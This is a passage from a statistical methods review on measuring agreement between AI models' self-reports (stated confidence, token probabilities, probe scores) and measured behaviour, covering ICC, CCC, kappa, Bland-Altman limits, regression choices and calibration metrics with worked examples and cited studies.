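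Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, used the one-way ICC to study how consistently AI agents perform. They ran two agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that requires tools and several steps of reasoning. At the hardest level, GPT-4o was right in 6.6% of attempts and had an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 was right in 44.2% and had an ICC of 0.63. They concluded that GPT-5 was also much more consistent.

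This is true only relative to the differences between questions. Right-or-wrong results have a total variance of p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and the ICC is the share of this variance that lies between questions. The remaining variance, between runs on the same question, is about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5's results on a given question therefore varied more from run to run. Its ICC was higher because it solved some questions reliably and others almost never, whereas GPT-4o failed nearly everything. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the variance within questions next to the ICC, which would show GPT-5's greater variation between runs.

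A judge model's agreement with itself across runs also doesn't show that its verdicts are right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judge models can reproduce their verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability coefficient above 0.95, and still strongly favour the answer in a particular position.

### Verbal grades

Researchers often translate an index into a word, but an absolute-agreement index of 0.76 can be "poor", "good" or "excellent" depending on the scale they use. MedCalc quotes a scale by McBride on which a CCC below 0.90 is "poor" and one from 0.95 to 0.99 is "substantial". Mustahsan and colleagues use a scale for ICCs by Koo and Li, on which 0.75 is already "good". Zaki and colleagues cite one by Rosner on which the same value is "excellent".

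In an invented example from the 2013 review, an automatic machine measures the blood pressure of ten patients twice, and the second reading differs from the first by between −10 and 14 mmHg. Zaki and colleagues say the machine has poor reliability, and point out that this can't be seen from the correlation of 0.98. But the absolute-agreement ICC for their data works out at 0.76, which is excellent on the scale they cite.

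Sometimes a grade does no harm because the researchers have a specific decision to make. Penn State's course page *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* describes a trial in which nurses drew blood every hour through the night to track cortisol, and the participants hated it. Total cortisol calculated from two-hourly samples had a CCC of 0.95 with the hourly figure (95% interval 0.93 to 0.96). The researchers judged this excellent and switched to two-hourly samples, though the interval covers both "moderate" and "substantial" on McBride's scale. It would have been better to justify the switch by the largest error in total cortisol that the planned studies could tolerate.

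### Indices that use a tolerance

Two indices express agreement by the size of the differences. The coverage probability is the share of differences that fall within a tolerance chosen in advance. For the company that can tolerate 10 points, three of the ten questions have differences within that tolerance (10, 5 and 0), so the coverage probability is 30%. The total deviation index is the boundary that contains a chosen share of the differences, usually 95%. It is useful when no tolerance has been chosen.

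With many items, a researcher can simply count and sort the differences. Parker and colleagues give formulas that assume normally distributed differences:

coverage probability = 2Φ(δ / √M) − 1

95% total deviation index = 1.96 × √M

Here δ is the tolerance, M is the average squared difference, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With an M of 825, the coverage within 10 points is 27% and the total deviation index is 56 points. The formulas treat the differences as centred on zero, so they are rough when the bias is large. A normal distribution with a mean of 24 and an SD of 16.6 has only about 18% of its values within 10 points of zero.

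In the breathing-rate data, the coverage within 5 breaths per minute was 63%, against a target of 95%, and the total deviation index was 10.9. Both figures show much more clearly than a CCC of 0.68 that the chest band can't replace the reference device. Neither shows the direction of the errors, so Parker and colleagues recommend also plotting the differences. Coverage probability seems the best single number for self-reports that share a unit with the comparison measure, because it directly measures what a user wants to know and doesn't rise just because the questions vary more. It does depend on which questions the researcher includes if the errors are larger on some than others.

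Language model researchers already use a version of this under another name. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation through many languages, reports how often two judges' scores on a five-point scale differ by at most one point. Three judge models gave identical scores 59% of the time and scores within one point of each other 92% of the time.

### Kappa for categories

Some self-reports are categories, such as "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. The simplest index is the share of items on which both measures give the same category, but two measures can often match by luck. If a model and a checker each label 95% of answers "correct" at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

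κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of matches expected if the two measures were independent but each used its categories as often as it actually did. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the consensus of ten physicians on 87.8% of 200 items. Kappa was 0.694, which implies chance agreement of about 60%. A variant that sets chance agreement at 50% gave 0.756. The average physician had a kappa of 0.709 when compared with the other nine, which is a more useful yardstick for the model's kappa than any verbal grade.

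Plain kappa counts a confusion of "low" with "high" as no worse than one of "low" with "medium". Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight, usually the square of the number of steps between the categories:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

This is the CCC formula, with category numbers in place of measurements. Quadratic weighted kappa therefore shares the weaknesses of the CCC, including its dependence on the range. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) shows how much the weighting can matter. For one set of automated scores of French essays, plain kappa was 0.48 and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.89. The scores matched exactly for 57% of essays and were within one level for 98%. For human raters, weighted kappa was similar, at 0.91, but plain kappa was 0.70 and exact agreement was 75%. Looking only at weighted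 kappa would have missed most of the gap between the automated scores and the human ones.

Weighted kappa is nevertheless the usual choice in this field. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed 65 studies and took a quadratic weighted kappa from 38 of them and a correlation from 22. Three of the others used an ICC.

Applying kappa to stated confidence and token probability requires dividing the probabilities into bands, and the result depends on where the boundaries are. If the model can state its confidence as a number, it is better to use that number without banding it.

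### What language model studies have compared

In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) chose the CCC over Pearson's r explicitly because r ignores shifts and changes of scale. They tested 19 models on questions in nine Bengali dialects, had a judge model score the answers, and checked its scores against those of other judge models, which gave a CCC of 0.861. The CCC suits this comparison because all the judges applied the same scoring rules.

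They also used the CCC to compare automated measures of translation quality with human ratings of 125 translations, after putting all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. But a word-overlap score of 0.4 doesn't mean the same as a human rating of 4 out of 10, so a low CCC could reflect the difference in scales rather than the quality of the measure. Their judge model used the same 0-to-10 scale as the human raters, so its CCC is easier to interpret.

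*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* compared models' average scores at two cancer centres and found a CCC of 0.961 for safety, 0.948 for the quality of decisions and 0.766 for faithfulness to the evidence. The fairly narrow range of the faithfulness scores (73.5 to 95.5) probably does not explain their low CCC, because the safety scores had an even narrower range (77.5 to 97.1) and the highest CCC. The decision scores may have shifted slightly between centres, since the three models with the best decisions all scored 2.7 to 4.4 points higher at the second. Such a shift hardly affects the CCC when the models' scores range from about 30 to 86.

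A pooled index can also hide large differences between tasks. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's marks with those of human examiners on 67 recordings of medical students' practice consultations. The ICC was 0.41 overall but 0.85 for exercises that involved only a patient and no documents.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* is the only one of these studies concerned with self-reports, and it used an ICC to compare human raters with judge models. On 300 texts, the ICC was 0.51 for guardedness and 0.12 for deference, while the correlations were 0.60 and 0.14. The researchers deliberately chose texts with a wide range of scores, which they warn raises the figures.

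## Separating bias from noise when neither measure is exact

In the ten-question example, each success rate came from several hundred attempts, so nearly all the disagreement came from the stated confidence. Most studies have a noisier comparison measure. A gap between two noisy readings can come from bias or random error in the self-report, or from random error in the other measure, and one pair of readings per question isn't enough to separate them.

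### Five figures and six unknowns

Suppose each question has a true value T, such as the model's actual chance of answering it correctly. A standard model of the two measures is

comparison measure: x = T + e₁

self-report: y = a + bT + e₂

The comparison measure is right on average but has a random error e₁. The self-report has a fixed bias a, a slope b that differs from 1 if there is proportional bias, and a random error e₂. The errors are independent of T and of each other. That makes six unknowns: a, b, the mean and variance of T, and the variances of the two errors. For roughly normal data, single pairs of readings supply only five equations:

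mean(x) = mean(T)

mean(y) = a + b × mean(T)

var(x) = var(T) + var(e₁)

var(y) = b² × var(T) + var(e₂)

cov(x, y) = b × var(T)

Suppose the measured values average 60 and the self-reports 70, both have an SD of 20, and they correlate at 0.5. Each row of this table fits those figures exactly:

| Fixed bias a | Slope b | SD of true values | Error SD, measured value | Error SD, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
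| 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| −50 | 2 | 10 | 17.3 | 0 |

The self-report might change half as much as the true value, by the same amount, or twice as much, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not determine which. The uncertainty is smaller when the correlation r is high, because the slope b must lie between r × SD(y)/SD(x) and SD(y)/(r × SD(x)). For the ten questions, those bounds are 0.338 and 0.346.

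Repeated readings of one measure provide the missing equation. If repeats show that var(e₁) is 200, then var(T) is 400 − 200 = 200, b is 200/200 = 1, and the other unknowns follow. A success rate doesn't need separate repeats, because its error variance is p(1 − p)/N for N independent attempts at a question with success probability p. The researcher can estimate this variance for each question and average the results.

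In simulations reported in *A new statistical methodology overcame the defects of the Bland & Altman method*, Taffé, Halfon and Halfon's method estimated bias and precision well with 100 people, each with 10 to 15 readings from the reference and one from the new device. With 20 people and three to five repeats, it estimated a fixed bias of −4 as −5.15 on average and a slope of 1.2 as 1.25. Estimating precision typically took at least 8 to 12 repeats.

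### What counts as a repeat

Unlike a blood pressure reading, a measurement of a language model can be repeated in several ways, which capture different sources of noise.

| What the researcher repeats or changes | Noise it captures |
|---|---|
| Asks the same question in a new conversation | Random choice of tokens in the self-report |
| Rewords the request for a self-report | Sensitivity to wording |
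| Reorders the answer options | Sensitivity to position |
| Collects a new set of attempts | Sampling error in the success rate |
| Retrains the probe on different texts | Chance features of the training texts |
| Uses a probe from another layer | Dependence on the choice of layer |

At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so repeated runs usually give the same number. The SD of the repeats is then zero, but this overstates the precision, since a small change of wording might still move the number by 10 points. The expected value over the digit tokens has the same problem, because the same prompt gives the same probabilities. In both cases, the researcher has to vary the prompt to estimate the noise.

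Bland and Altman point out that readings with a consistent difference between them are not true replicates, so repeats should have the same average. If one wording produces stated confidence 8 points higher than another, the researcher should treat the two wordings as separate methods with a bias between them. A probe from another layer is a weaker repeat than a retrained probe, because it may have a different scale or respond to a different feature of the text. But two probes trained on largely the same texts share some of their errors, so the difference between their scores understates the noise.

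Bland and Altman recommend using each method at least twice per person, in random order, to avoid effects of time and order. Asking a language model the same question twice in one conversation doesn't give independent readings, because its first answer is part of the text it processes when it gives the second. The researcher can instead copy the conversation up to the question and ask the question once in each copy.

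Some errors recur on every repeat. For example, a model might always overstate its chances on chess questions. Statisticians call this an interaction between item and method. It is part of e₂ in the model above, but repeating the self-report doesn't reveal it. It therefore seems safer to measure the success rate repeatedly, since it has no such error if the marking is correct, and obtain var(e₂) by subtraction. A probe may well have recurring errors too, and retraining it on similar texts would not reveal them.

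### How closely two noisy measures can agree

Suppose a researcher asks for a model's confidence in five answers, twice each, in separate copies of the conversation:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report (%) | 70 | 85 | 90 | 75 | 95 |
| Second report (%) | 80 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Difference | 10 | 0 | −10 | 5 | −5 |

The within-item SD describes how far single reports scatter around their average for the same answer. With n pairs of reports it is

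s = √[Σd² / (2n)] = √(250 / 10) = 5 points

The difference between two reports includes the error in each, so its SD is √2 × s. The repeatability coefficient is 1.96 times this, or 2.77 × s, which is 13.9 points here. About 95% of pairs of repeated reports should differ by less than that. With more than two reports per answer, s is the square root of the average within-answer variance. This avoids an objection raised by Zaki and colleagues. They found seven studies that used limits of agreement to assess repeatability, and considered the method unsuitable because it allows only two readings per subject.

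The same arithmetic limits how closely two different measures can agree. If their errors are independent, the SD of the differences is at least

√[var(e₁) + var(e₂)]

This is why the two unbiased measures in the earlier example, each with an error SD of 5 points, had limits of agreement of about ±14 points. Recurring errors and proportional bias widen the limits.

A researcher can compare this minimum with the observed limits. In the peak-flow study, the repeated readings imply that noise alone would give limits of about ±49 l/min. The observed limits were almost ±78 l/min around the bias, so the two meters also differed in ways specific to each person. Sotgia and colleagues use a similar comparison to test laboratory methods. Two methods with imprecisions of 4% and 3% have a combined imprecision of √(4² + 3²) = 5%, which gives expected limits of ±9.8%. For two ways of measuring uric acid,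 the expected limits were ±16.35% and most readings fell inside the acceptance band. For two ways of measuring the amino acid homocysteine, the expected limits were ±10.07% and many readings fell outside the band. On their graph, Sotgia and colleagues apply the limits to each reading's distance from the average of its pair, which is only half the difference between the two readings. The test therefore accepts differences up to twice the expected limits, and the homocysteine methods still failed it.

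Reports with an error SD of 5 points are barely usable for a company that can tolerate an error of 10 points. If the model has about an 80% chance of success on each question, then with 20 attempts per question the measured success rate has an error SD of 8.9 points, and the limits of agreement are at least ±20 points. With unlimited attempts, the limits would still be ±9.8. Unlike averaging repeated reports, adding attempts is a fair way to narrow the limits, because errors in the measured success rate come from the study and don't affect the company's users.

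### Where false trends come from

The trend in a Bland-Altman plot depends on the covariance between the difference and the mean, which multiplies out to

cov(y − x, (x + y)/2) = ½[var(y) + cov(x, y) − cov(x, y) − var(x)]

= ½[var(y) − var(x)]

The plot therefore has a trend whenever the two measures have different variances. Under the measurement model, this becomes

½[(b² − 1) × var(T) + var(e₂) − var(e₁)]

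The term containing b is proportional bias. The rest is the difference in noise between the two measures, which creates a trend even when b is 1.

The effect can be very large when a study has only one attempt per question. Suppose a model's true chances of success average 80% with an SD of 15 points, and it states each of them exactly. The expected slopes in the plot are:

| Attempts per question | Slope in the plot |
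|---|---|
| 1 | −1.21 |
| 20 | −0.14 |
| 200 | −0.02 |

With one attempt, the slope for these perfect reports is steeper than the −0.985 for the badly biased reports in the ten-question example. A researcher who plots stated confidence against single right-or-wrong answers in this way would find severe proportional bias where none exists.

In Bland and Altman's blood pressure data, the finger readings had a variance of 658 and the arm readings 542, and the difference rose slightly with the mean. If the two methods are equally noisy, each has an error SD of about 10 mmHg, and the finger readings rise by 1.12 mmHg for each 1 mmHg of true pressure. But the data fit equally well with no proportional bias and error SDs of 12.7 mmHg at the finger and 6.8 mmHg at the arm. Bland and Altman acknowledge that unequal errors can create a trend and that repeated measurements are needed to estimate those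 errors. They expect the effect to be noticeable only when one method is much noisier than the other, which is a reasonable assumption for many clinical devices but not for single right-or-wrong answers.

### Hopkins's criticism and the replies

Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, argued that researchers should abandon the Bland-Altman plot because of such trends. In his simulation, a manufacturer uses regression to convert an instrument's raw readings into the units of a trusted measure, and a researcher then tests the calibrated instrument on 400 new people. Regressing the trusted measure on the instrument gave a slope of 1.03, close to the expected 1. The Bland-Altman plot had a slope of 0.19, which suggested that the instrument read too high at the bottom of the range and too low at the top.

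This happens because regression pulls predictions towards the average, so calibrated readings vary less than the trusted measure. If the two correlate at r, the expected slope in the plot is

2(1 − r²) / (1 + 3r²)

and a slope of 0.19 corresponds to an r of about 0.84. Hopkins also describes a case without calibration, in which two unbiased measures have error SDs of 1 and 2 and the true values have an SD of 5. The plot again shows a trend, but its expected slope is only about 0.06.

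Batterham (2004) replied in *Commentary on Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses* that the false trend depends on how large the errors are relative to the range of true values. The trend disappeared when the true values had an SD of 30 and the errors were 5 and 1 (the formula gives a slope of about 0.01). He accepted regression for calibrating an instrument against a trusted measure, but was not ready to call limits of agreement redundant for comparing two methods when neither is a gold standard.

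Regression can also suggest a bias that isn't there. In the simulated data that Bland and Altman published in 2003, both measures were unbiased, yet regressing Y on X gave

Y = 1.49 + 0.84X

and regressing X on Y gave a slope of 0.89. Noise in the predictor flattens the line in both directions. They criticise a report on a body-fat scanner that interpreted a slope of 0.85 as evidence that the scanner underestimated fat in lean women and overestimated it in fatter ones.

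This dispute is partly about what bias means. In the middle row of the first table, the self-report is 10 points too high on average, b is 1 and both measures are equally noisy. If the model states 90%, removing the bias gives 80%. But the average true value for questions with a stated 90% is only 70%, because reports that high are often partly due to chance. A researcher studying how the model's reports relate to the truth wants the 80% correction, while a user deciding whether to trust one answer wants the 70% prediction, which Hopkins's regression provides. The trend in his simulation is also partly real in the researcher's sense, because if the trusted measure were exact and r were 0.84, the calibrated reading would rise by only 0.7 for each unit of true value.

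### Taffé's criticism

Taffé and colleagues object that limits of agreement show how noisy the difference between two devices is, but not how precise each device is. Their method first estimates each person's true value from repeated reference readings, pulling the estimate towards the group average when the readings are noisy. It then regresses the new device's readings on these estimates and uses the residuals to estimate the device's error at each level of the true value.

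The researchers tried the new method on ten intensive care patients with an irregular heartbeat, comparing two automatic cuffs with a catheter in the artery. For one cuff's diastolic pressure, the Bland-Altman regression implied a slope of 1.26, while the new method gave 0.88. These slopes imply proportional biases in opposite directions, but both confidence intervals (0.98 to 1.55 and −0.01 to 1.77) include 1, which would mean no proportional bias. The researchers acknowledge that ten patients can't establish which estimate is closer to the truth, so their simulations are better evidence for the method.

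A later simulation shows that noise can also hide a real bias. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two*, compared an almost exact measure with a noisy one that had a fixed bias of 7 and a slope of 0.75. The Bland-Altman analysis gave a fixed bias of −2.2 and a slope of 0.99, so it missed the proportional bias. Regressing the noisy measure on the almost exact one gave 5.4 and 0.79. By the covariance formula, the trend almost vanished because the two measures had nearly equal expected variances, about 52.4 and 52.2. The lower slope reduced the noisy measure's variance, measurement error increased it, and the simulation's settings happened to balance the two effects.

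They found a similar pattern in real data from a phone app that estimates calories from photographs of food, which they compared with a dietician's weighing. The Bland-Altman line was almost flat, while regression on the dietician's values suggested that the app overestimated low-calorie items and underestimated high-calorie ones. (When they analysed low- and high-calorie items separately, the patterns changed, so a single straight line did not describe the app well.)

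These criticisms are strongest against using the trend in the plot to diagnose proportional bias. The plain limits of agreement still describe how far apart the two readings usually are, provided the spread is fairly constant and the items resemble those the measures will be used on. For self-reports, it is best to use the limits to judge whether one measure can replace the other, and repeated measurements to find the source of the disagreement.

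### Choosing a regression line

Ordinary regression of y on x minimises the squared vertical distances from the line, which treats x as exact. If x has independent errors, the estimated slope shrinks to

b / [1 + var(e₁)/var(T)]

Taffé and colleagues suggest that var(T) should be at least 100 times var(e₁), which keeps the shrinkage to about 1%. In the example with an average chance of 80% and an SD of 15 points, this would take about 600 attempts per question. With 20 attempts, perfect self-reports would have a slope of about 0.77.

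Deming regression allows for errors in both measures but needs the ratio of their variances, λ = var(e₂)/var(e₁). The slope is

b = {var(y) − λ·var(x) + √[(var(y) − λ·var(x))² + 4λ·cov(x, y)²]} / [2·cov(x, y)]

The ratio λ should include recurring errors as well as variation between repeats. If the researcher estimates λ only from repeated reports, it may be too small and the slope too steep.

Least-products regression sets the size of the slope to SD(y)/SD(x). Calibrating readings this way removes the overall trend from their Bland-Altman plot, because the calibrated readings have the same variance as the reference. But Hopkins objects to giving equal weight to a practical measure and a trusted one, and Batterham notes that least-products regression can increase prediction errors.

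Passing-Bablok regression draws a line through every pair of points and takes a median of the slopes, adjusted so that the result doesn't depend on which measure is on which axis. A few outliers have little influence on it. The method assumes that the relationship is linear and that the two measures' errors have similarly shaped distributions, with SDs in the same ratio as the slope. It works less well when self-reports cluster on a few round numbers, because many of the lines are then flat. Software often tests whether the confidence interval for the slope includes 1 and the one for the intercept includes 0. Agreement may not be close even if both do, because a small, noisy sample has wide intervals and the test ignores the scatter around the line.

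| Regression of self-report on measured value | Slope, ten questions | Slope, first example in this section |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, measured value treated as exact | 0.338 | 0.5 |
| Deming, equal error variances | 0.339 | 1 |
| Least-products | 0.342 | 1 |
| Passing-Bablok | 0.333 | Needs the individual readings |
| Ordinary in reverse, self-report treated as exact | 0.346 | 2 |

The assumption about noise hardly affects the answer when the correlation is 0.99 but largely determines it when the correlation is 0.5, so a study should report where that assumption came from.

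### Calibrating the ten questions

To predict the measured success rate from a stated confidence, the researcher regresses the measured values on the reports. Ordinary regression is appropriate here even though the reports may be noisy, because future reports will contain the same kind of noise. For the ten questions the line is

measured = −180.6 + 2.886 × stated

with a residual SD of 4.2 points. It differs slightly from the conversion obtained earlier by rearranging the Bland-Altman trend, because this line minimises the error in the predicted success rate.

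The 95% prediction limits for a new question with a stated confidence of y₀ are

prediction ± 2.31 × 4.2 × √[1 + 1/10 + (y₀ − 83)²/660]

where 2.31 is the multiplier for ten items and two fitted coefficients, 83 is the average report, and 660 is the sum of the reports' squared distances from that average. A stated 80% gives a prediction of 50%, with limits of 40% and 61%. A stated 70% gives 21%, with limits of 10% and 33%. The margin is therefore between 10 and 11 points, slightly more than the company's tolerance, although 1.96 residual SDs would suggest only 8. The line also fails outside the range of the data, since a stated 60% gives −7% and a stated 100% gives 108%.

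Least squares always makes the residuals average zero, so the calibrated reports' lack of average bias on these ten questions is no evidence that the conversion works. A fairer check is to leave out each question in turn, fit the line to the other nine, and predict the missing value. The typical (root mean square) error then rises from 3.8 to 4.6 points, and the largest error is 7.4 points.

This still tests the line only on similar questions. Suppose the company tries five questions from another subject. The model states 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and the measured values are 20%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 75%. The calibrated reports are all too high, by 14 points on average, even though the stated and measured values correlate at 0.98. New data should therefore cover the subjects, prompts and models where the company wants to use the conversion, and the researcher should compute the bias and limits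 again without refitting the line.

The calibration also has to match the way the company collects reports. Suppose that, without noise, reports would have an SD of 8 points across questions, and that the noise in a single report has an SD of 5 points. A line fitted to averages of ten reports would be about a third too steep for single reports, because averaging removes most of the noise that flattens the line.

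### Turns within conversations

Successive turns of a conversation share a topic and a history, so they aren't independent observations. Suppose a researcher compares stated and measured chances of success at ten turns in each of 40 conversations. A simple mixed model for the difference at turn i of conversation j is

dᵢⱼ = bias + cⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where cⱼ is an offset shared by the whole conversation and eᵢⱼ is the variation from turn to turn. If c has an SD of 6 points and e has an SD of 8, a single difference has an SD of √(6² + 8²) = 10, and the limits of agreement are the bias ± 19.6.

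The grouping has a larger effect on the uncertainty of the bias. Treating the 400 turns as independent gives a standard error of 10/√400 = 0.5 points. The correct value is

√(6²/40 + 8²/400) = 1.03

so the 400 turns are worth about 94 independent ones. Doubling the number of turns per conversation would reduce the standard error only to 0.99, while doubling the number of conversations would reduce it to 0.73.

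The same separation is useful for associations, including those between measures with no common unit, such as mood ratings and probe scores. Correlating the conversation averages shows whether conversations with higher ratings also have higher probe scores. To test whether the rating changes with the probe score within a conversation, the researcher subtracts each conversation's average from both measures and correlates what remains. As with pooled models, the two correlations can differ in sign. If both measures drift upwards as conversations go on, the within-conversation correlation may reflect only that drift, so the analysis should also adjust for turn number.

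To estimate noise, the researcher needs repeated readings at the same turn, taken in separate copies of the conversation, because the quantity itself may change between turns. A mixed model can then include separate terms for variation between conversations, between turns and between repeated readings. Brousseau et al. (2026) stress that without repeated measurements, researchers can't distinguish disagreement between methods from poor repeatability.

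Brousseau et al. reviewed 29 publications that applied limits of agreement and other methods to repeated clinical data. In ten, the conclusion depended on the statistical method. In nine of those, the limits of agreement indicated that the two instruments disagreed, while an alternative method indicated that they agreed. The reviewers sometimes had to infer a publication's conclusion or criterion, and they did not assess the quality of the studies, so the count doesn't show which method was right. They recommend limits that allow for the correlation between repeated measurements, either by adjusting the original method or by using a mixed model.

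The simple mixed model assumes that turns in the same conversation are equally related, but neighbouring turns are often more alike than distant ones. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole conversations, avoids this assumption. The middle 95% of the resampled estimates gives a confidence interval for the bias and for each limit. The method needs a reasonable number of conversations, since a handful can't represent the variation between conversations. If several conversations start from the same script, the researcher should resample scripts instead.

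## Studies of stated confidence, preferences and behaviour

Most studies of stated confidence compare it with whether the model's answers are correct. They usually report two statistics, one of which, calibration error, measures a kind of agreement. Studies of preferences and behaviour tend to report only correlations, often because the two measures they compare have no common unit.

### Calibration error and AUROC

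To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bands by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in band b − accuracy in band b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total. Confidence and accuracy are both probabilities, so one can be subtracted from the other. But the ECE discards the direction of each difference, and errors within a band can cancel out. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on two equally common kinds of question. It is always right on one kind and right 40% of the time on the other. The ECE is zero, although every report is off by 30 points. Limits of agreement would show those errors if the researcher had the model attempt each question many times.

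The AUROC, introduced earlier, uses only the order of the confidence values. It measures discrimination, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Over many attempts at the ten questions from the earlier example, the two statistics would be:

| Confidence used | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.24 | 0.775 |
| The measured probability itself | 0 | 0.781 |

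The ECE equals the bias of 24 points because no band has an accuracy above its average confidence. The bias does not affect the AUROC, which is 0.775. Perfect reports would reach only 0.781, because the model sometimes fails on questions it usually gets right.

Small samples inflate the ECE because chance differences in either direction count as errors. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and always states 80% confidence, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy in a band of ten answers will still average about 10 points.

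### Metacognitive bias and sensitivity

Psychologists make a similar distinction when they study confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, separate metacognitive bias, a general tendency towards high or low confidence, from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones. The simplest measure of bias is a person's average confidence. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) points out that people can raise or lower this average at will, so a measure of metacognitive ability should not depend on it.

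Metacognitive bias corresponds to bias in the clinical sense only when people state their confidence as a probability, because a researcher can then compare a stated 70% with the share of answers given at that confidence that were correct. A rating of 4 on an arbitrary scale has no such reference value.

Fleming and Lau also warn that metacognitive bias can distort the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Adding a constant to every confidence report leaves r unchanged only if the scale has room for the higher values. If people can answer only "high" or "low", greater confidence turns some of the lows into highs, which changes the correlation. According to *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021), the AUROC avoids this problem. This holds only while the reports remain distinct. A model whose confidence rises until it states 100% every time has an AUROC of 0.5, however well its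 reports separated right answers from wrong ones before the rise.

The Brier score combines bias and sensitivity. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fleming and Lau give its standard decomposition:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

The outcome variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. Calibration is the average squared gap between each stated value and the accuracy at that value, so lower is better. Resolution is the variance of those accuracies around p, so higher is better.

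In one of their examples, a person gets 60% of answers right, and states 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. Her reports separate right from wrong perfectly, so the AUROC is 1. But her average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high, and the Brier score is 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262. If she had said 60% every time, she would have scored 0.24, slightly better, with reports that separate nothing. (Fleming and Lau suggest that more varied ratings would raise her resolution, but by their formula it is already at its maximum.)

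Sensitivity also tends to rise with accuracy, so it is risky to compare the AUROCs of people or models that differ in skill. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend measuring efficiency in two-choice tasks as the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Here d′ is the strength of the evidence behind a person's choices, and meta-d′ is the strength of evidence that would produce the same confidence ratings in an ideal rater. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the choices is missing from the confidence ratings.

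### Medical exam questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the letter. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability, though the paper's main table gives slightly different ranges of 0.51 to 0.70 and 0.70 to 0.87. Token probability had the higher AUROC in every model.

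For Llama 3.1-70b, the best cut-off for stated confidence was 85%, and 90% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones were above it. The best cut-off for token probability was 99%, and 66% of the right answers and 9.6% of the wrong ones were above it.

The Brier scores add information about bias. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had a low Brier score of 0.10, but stating 89% every time would give about the same score. For Gemma 2-9b, token probability had an AUROC of 0.74 but a Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time always gives. These token probabilities ranked the answers fairly well but were poor estimates of the chance that each answer was correct. In some of the larger models, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than token probability, although it was worse at separating correct answers from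 incorrect ones.

Both measures discriminated better in the more accurate models. Fleming and Lau argue that discrimination tends to improve with accuracy anyway, so this result doesn't show that the more accurate models are better at judging their own answers. Comparing the two measures within each model avoids this problem, since both concern the same answers.

Bentegeac and colleagues recommend token probability over stated confidence for spotting doubtful answers, and the AUROC is the right statistic to support that advice. They compare each measure with correctness but don't report how far the two measures differ on the same question. Typical values were 90 to 100 for stated confidence and 93 to 100 for token probability, so many of the differences are probably small, with a minority of large ones where the token probability drops and the stated confidence doesn't. Percentiles would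 describe such skewed differences better than the usual limits of agreement. The largest acceptable difference would also have to be very small, because with a cut-off of 99%, a gap of 2 points can change whether a doctor reviews the answer.

### The same calibration error with opposite biases

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows why the direction of the differences matters. The study kept each answer fixed and varied only the text before it when reading the token score. The token score's average ECE over the 20 combinations of model and dataset was almost the same after a bare question (0.309) as after the prompt that had produced the answer (0.308).

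But the average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average accuracy must have been between 42% and 46%. The token scores were therefore 27 to 31 points too low on average after the bare question and 27 to 31 points too high after the full prompt. Reporting the bias with its sign would have made this obvious.

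Changing the text also altered how the token score ranked the answers. Its average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. The measure with the higher AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes beyond sampling error. Most of the effect came from telling the model to give only a short guess, which was enough to put the token score slightly ahead. Moving the word "Answer:" from the question to the start of the reply had little effect. Bentegeac and colleagues read the token probability in the reply that contained the answer, the kind of context that favours this measure most.

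The rule for marking answers also affects the results. When *Same Answer, Different Confidence* required an exact match with the reference answer, average accuracy fell by about 11 points on the three datasets where the researchers tested this. The difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated confidence and token score changed by 0.181 after a bare question. It changed by 0.005 after the full prompt, because both measures were already too high and lower accuracy worsened the calibration of both. Changing the marking rule would amount to changing the reference method in a clinical comparison.

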